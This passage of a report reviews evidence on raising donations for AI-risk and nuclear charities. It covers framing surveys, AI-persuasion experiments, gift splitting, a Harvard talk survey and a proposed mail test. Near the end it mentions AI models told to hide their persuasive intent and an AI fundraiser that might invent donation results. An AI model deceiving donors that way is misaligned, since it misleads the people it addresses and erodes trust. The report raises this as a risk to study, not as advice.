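| They respond to visible suffering | Make the harm concrete | None; tested on other causes, with mixed results |
| They prefer a cause of their own | Let them split a gift with a favourite charity | One experiment with a catastrophic risk charity; the rest mostly on global poverty |

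Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes came closest to testing the effect of naming a charity. Among people who were shown a single epidemic, nuclear or AI charity, almost a quarter donated to it. But everyone in the experiment saw a charity's name, so nobody can tell how much the name affected donations.

### What to call the cause

In 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how people react to different names and descriptions. In one, about 1,400 US adults said how much they liked or disliked "a movement that promotes giving resources" to each of eight causes. For each cause, they saw either a moderate description or a more controversial one. For AI risk, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction.

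The controversial wording generally made causes less popular, but Americans were just as positive about pandemic preparedness when the description mentioned the destruction of humanity. Only the moderate description of AI risk included a remedy, so people may have been reacting to the lack of one in the controversial description as much as to the word "extinction". Testing a description that mentioned both extinction and regulation would help to separate the two effects.

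Another study, with about 2,100 US adults, compared terms such as "existential security" with descriptions of what they mean. A third of the respondents saw only the terms, a third only the descriptions, and a third both. Most terms were less popular without a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers, presumably not knowing what the terms meant. In all three forms, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well and "longtermism", or concern about the far future, did badly. Nuclear war appeared only in a list of dangers, alongside pandemics and asteroids, so the study provides little evidence about how to describe nuclear charities.

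The last study asked about 1,200 UK adults how much they liked several ideas and causes, on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were also the subjects people most wanted to learn about. Beforehand, traders on the forecasting site Manifold had put the chance that Britons would prefer effective giving to AI safety at 72 percent.

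### Why people can like AI safety but not donations to it

The British score looks hard to reconcile with Pulse, in which AI risk tied for last in donation support. A score of 6.00 out of 7 would be +2.0 on Pulse's scale from −3 to +3, close to the +2.2 for donations to mental health and above the +1.1 for AI risk.

Part of the difference probably comes from the other causes on each list. Pulse respondents rated AI risk alongside cancer research and mental health, while the only traditional cause on the British list was climate change. Rethink Priorities notes that people who rate every item tend to compare them, and AI safety may have seemed concrete and sensible next to longtermism.

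The questions also differed. Someone could like AI safety but be lukewarm about donors giving money to it, just as most people like road safety but may expect taxes to pay for it and see no reason to donate. The name may matter too, because "AI safety" sounds more appealing than "AI risk." The respondents also lived in different countries.

Rethink Priorities could find out which of these differences matters by randomly varying both the name and the question within one American survey, while keeping Pulse's list of ten causes. If people said they liked "AI safety" but it still scored about +1.1 for donations, the question would be the main reason the results differ. Until someone runs this test, an AI charity would be unwise to take the British result as evidence that people are ready to give.

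### From a better opinion to a gift

An appeal can change opinions without producing much action. For the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities and FarmKind, an organisation that promotes effective giving to farmed animal charities, designed messages about those charities. The messages made a donation seem more useful, but they barely raised interest in giving $25 a month and did not reliably increase requests for more information.

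Rethink Priorities deliberately kept its offer of information plain to avoid pushing people into unpaid effort, and a real campaign with pictures and a donation button might do better. People who were told that they need not change their diet found the appeal slightly less compelling, perhaps because the reassurance raised an objection they had not been thinking about.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions. In September 2025, 8,000 British adults had a short text conversation with an AI model. About a fifth of them discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The model tried to persuade the rest to support a real petition by one of eight organisations, such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's petition to stop the risk of nuclear war. Participants could then sign the petition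 and give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50p and £4.

Persuasion raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points and the average gift by 8p. Participants could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, and persuasion made them 11.3 percentage points less likely to do so. The results were fairly consistent across the eight organisations, which is encouraging for nuclear charities. But each organisation had only about 1,000 participants, with roughly 200 in the neutral group, so the result for CND alone would be much less certain than the overall average.

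A second study, with 9,950 people in March 2026, compared eight ways of persuading people, this time without CND. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get people to sign it. Facts raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 points when it could combine all the methods. The approaches that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures in either study. But the first study compared only 15 approaches and the second only eight, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

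Even so, a charity should choose between appeals by trying both and counting the gifts, not just by asking people which version they find convincing.

The researchers also found that persuasion mostly changed the opinions of people who had not already supported the petition and the actions of those who had. If this is true of donations too, AI and nuclear charities may need different approaches. Americans already think nuclear weapons are an important issue, so more facts about the danger may add little, and a nuclear charity might do better to give people something specific to fund. An AI charity may have to persuade more people that the problem is serious before asking them for money.

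### Showing what a gift achieves

The best evidence for explaining what a gift achieves comes from fundraising for Save the Children, which doesn't face the difficulties that AI and nuclear work do. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI model competed with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants chatted by text with the model or a canvasser, usually for about ten minutes, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A comparison group discussed something unrelated with an AI model. The researchers told the persuading model to give concrete facts about how individual donations lead to measurable results.

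The model raised the average gift by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

It is less clear that the facts about results made the difference, because the researchers gave the model no other strategy to compare them with. Participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven things that might encourage giving, including emotional appeal and help with making a plan. The model also wrote faster than any person could, and the canvassers could not paste in prepared answers. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either the model or the canvassers.

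A charity that copied the experiment would lose money. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so each ten-minute conversation cost about £2 in pay and brought in an extra 21p. Outside a paid study, the hard part would be getting people to start the conversation.

A nuclear charity would also find it harder to show donors results. Save the Children can point to children it has fed or treated, while a nuclear charity can at best describe a plausible link between a gift and a decision. For example, it might say that a donation paid for a meeting where retired officials worked out a proposal, and that a government later adopted part of it. This would address doubts about whether private gifts can affect what governments do, but nobody has tested whether donors find such a story as convincing as a count of children helped.

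Talking to an AI system does not by itself make people more generous. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with no one. The advisers had no instructions to raise money. The average gift was £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People trusted ChatGPT much more than the human advisers, but in 87 percent of conversations it supported what they already meant to do. Trust in an adviser evidently does little to increase donations unless the adviser argues for giving.

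### Sharing a gift with a favourite charity

Donors who care most about cancer research may still be willing to give something to another cause if they can keep supporting their own. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, tested this with Americans who could give away up to $100 or keep it. They carried out the decision of one participant chosen at random. Each participant named a favourite charity and then read about Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms.

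| Choice | Without a split | With a 50/50 split on offer |
|---|---|---|
| All to the favourite charity | 82% | 46% |
| Half to each | not offered | 52% |
| All to Deworm the World | 18% | 3% |
| Average gift to Deworm the World | $8.23 | $14.51 |

Letting donors split a gift between their favourite charity and Deworm the World raised donations to Deworm the World by 76 percent. Total giving did not change, so the extra money came from the favourite charities. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much good those charities would have done with the money compared with Deworm the World, and people they fund, such as cancer researchers, might object.

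People seem to accept a split because the first dollars to a favourite charity matter more to them than the last. In another experiment, participants chose between giving all the money to their favourite and splitting it. Raising the favourite's share of the split from one-tenth to four-tenths increased the proportion who preferred to split from 31 to 46 percent, but raising it from six-tenths to nine-tenths increased the proportion only from 59 to 64 percent.

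Caviola and Greene also tested the split with charities that work on animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, and found no significant difference in how much it helped. This is the most direct evidence that the technique could work for AI or nuclear charities, although one such result does not prove the effects are equal. Participants in the main experiment had also read that experts consider Deworm the World about 100 times as effective as a typical charity, a figure that no nuclear charity could honestly claim.

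Matching increased the effect in a further experiment, where the researchers added 5 percent to gifts that went entirely to the favourite charity, 25 percent to split gifts and 50 percent to gifts that went entirely to the recommended one. Average gifts to the recommended charity rose 55 percent, from $17.77 to $27.47. The matching cost $3.73 per participant and brought in an extra $9.70, so a donor who cares about the recommended charity could do more for it by paying for a match than by giving directly. In a small follow-up, about a third of participants were willing to put money into a matching fund.

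Caviola and Greene then used both techniques on a public donation website, Giving Multiplier. It raised more than $1.5 million from 3,450 donations in 14 months, including over $1 million for the recommended charities. Almost three-quarters of donors said they had not heard of the recommended charity they chose. The website had no comparison group, and its visitors had chosen to visit, so the results are better evidence that the idea can work than that it would appeal to most people.

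In its account of those 14 months, Giving Multiplier says that brief arguments have little or no effect on most people's attitudes and behaviour, so it works with their preferences. That is more pessimistic than the results of experiments by Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, in which information changed many choices about imaginary money. The disagreement matters less when donors split their gifts, because a charity can get half the gift without changing the donor's preferences. Rethink Priorities goes further with a fund that divides each donor's money among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. But donations to this fund, like those to Giving What We Can's combined fund, cannot show which of these causes the donors would have chosen.

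### Making the harm concrete

A charity could describe one person in detail to make up for the lack of visible victims, but the evidence that this raises donations is poor even for causes with obvious victims. According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, describing a specific victim reliably makes people feel stronger emotions but does not reliably increase how much they give.

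A technique called unit asking did better in that research. Fundraisers first ask what someone would give to help one child, then what they would give to help a whole group. Four studies found that this raised donations, and it seems to work whether or not people feel strongly about a particular victim. A nuclear charity could ask what a reader would give to protect one family from a nuclear attack, then what they would give to protect a city. However, readers might notice that no gift can protect a single family from nuclear war the way a gift can feed a single child.

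### An evening at Harvard

Some AI organisations try to persuade people through talks and books. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, gave a short talk. Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

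About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match survey answers from before and after for 89 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI, if developed largely unimpeded, would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about 6 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

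People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that the arguments are most persuasive to people who haven't heard them before, but the groups are very small.

People who attend a weekday evening talk about a book with that title are also probably already worried. Before the talk, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 national poll. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares did not ask about donations, so nobody knows whether the newcomers who became more worried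 would have given any money. MIRI could easily find out by offering half of a future audience a donation link and comparing what they give with what people give after a talk on another subject.

### Ways that outreach can backfire

The statement that the Harvard audience rated, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates use this comparison to show how serious they think the danger is, but many people reject it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of Americans in which 31 percent disagreed with the statement. Of those, 36 percent, or roughly one in nine of all respondents, said other problems were more important. Several objected specifically to the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others said that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent of those who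 disagreed) or was not yet a threat (22 percent).

Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with nuclear war might provoke a backlash but notes that its survey does not show this. Someone can reject the comparison and still become more worried about AI. In the framing studies, people also liked "global catastrophic risk reduction", whose description listed nuclear war alongside dangerous technologies but didn't name AI. Listing AI alongside nuclear war may therefore be safer than suggesting that it is as bad. The "not yet" objection may also have weakened since the break-ins of July 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

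Frightening appeals are risky for both causes. Americans who watched *The Day After* became gloomier about nuclear war without feeling more able to prevent it, and few of them acted. Vivid and emotional appeals did increase signing in the AI petition experiments, but participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended. Frightening appeals probably need to give people something they can do right away. They can still annoy people, and a few respondents in the survey about the AI statement complained of "doom and gloom".

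Scandals can do more lasting damage, because donors to AI and nuclear charities have to rely so heavily on trust. The collapse of FTX cost nuclear charities money they were expecting. It is less clear whether it also made ordinary donors more suspicious, especially since only 16 percent of Americans claimed to have heard of FTX.

Fundraising by AI could create a new kind of scandal. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. An AI model told to describe the results of donations against nuclear weapons could easily invent some, and donors would be unlikely to notice before a journalist reported it. In the petition experiments, the researchers also told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade people, and explained this to participants afterwards.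 If a charity hid this from its donors, the loss of trust could far outweigh the donations it gained.

### A test with real donors

A field test could compare these approaches by post. The Arms Control Association and MIRI both already ask the public for money, so they could run it with a small cancer research charity. A little-known charity would make a better comparison than a famous one, because people would be about equally unfamiliar with all three organizations.

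The charities would write to 84,000 American households that had recently given to charity. A computer would randomly assign each household to one of the three charities and one of four letters, making 12 groups of 7,000.

| Letter | Content | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Names the charity, describes its work and asks for a gift | People don't know where to give |
| Result | Adds an example of how earlier gifts led to a result | People doubt that gifts help |
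| Person | Adds the story of someone the problem has harmed | People respond to visible suffering |
| Split | Adds an offer to send half the gift to any charity the reader names | People prefer causes of their own |

The added passages should be about the same length, and independent experts should check the claims about results. The stories would be hardest to match. The nuclear letter could describe someone who fell ill after a weapons test, but the closest AI equivalent might be the much less moving story of an engineer who dealt with the July break-ins. Also, half the AI letters in every group could mention extinction, while the other half could refer only to making AI safe. This would test the wording from the framing studies on real gifts without extra postage.

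The mailing has to be large because few people answer such letters. If 2 percent gave in response to one letter and 3 percent in response to another, the charities would need about 3,800 households in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *Testing consumer theory*, a field experiment on matching gifts, had a similar number, with around 3,700 past ticket buyers in each group. It is more important to learn whether the result letter helps the nuclear charity more than the cancer charity, but that means comparing four groups instead of two, with about 7,000 households in each. At a dollar a letter, the whole mailing would cost $84,000, and a follow-up letter to every household would bring the total to $168,000. The response rates are guesses, so the charities should first send a few thousand letters to check them.

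The main measure should be the money each charity receives per letter sent. For the split letter, the researchers should also record what goes to the other charities. They could not see whether a household had cut its other giving, so they should ask some households later. After six months, everyone should get the same basic letter, to test whether any increase lasts longer than it did in the Save the Children experiment. A separate sample could read the letters and rate the charities without being asked for money, which would show whether the most convincing letter also raises the most.

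If the basic nuclear letter raised about as much as the basic cancer letter, the main obstacle to giving would seem to be that people don't know where to give, and nuclear charities could advertise more. If it raised much less but the result letter closed most of the gap, doubt would be the likelier obstacle. If the result letter helped all three charities by a similar amount, that would only mean it was better written. If no letter helped the nuclear charity much, the charity would probably do better to wait and send letters when a treaty or a vote gives people something definite to support.
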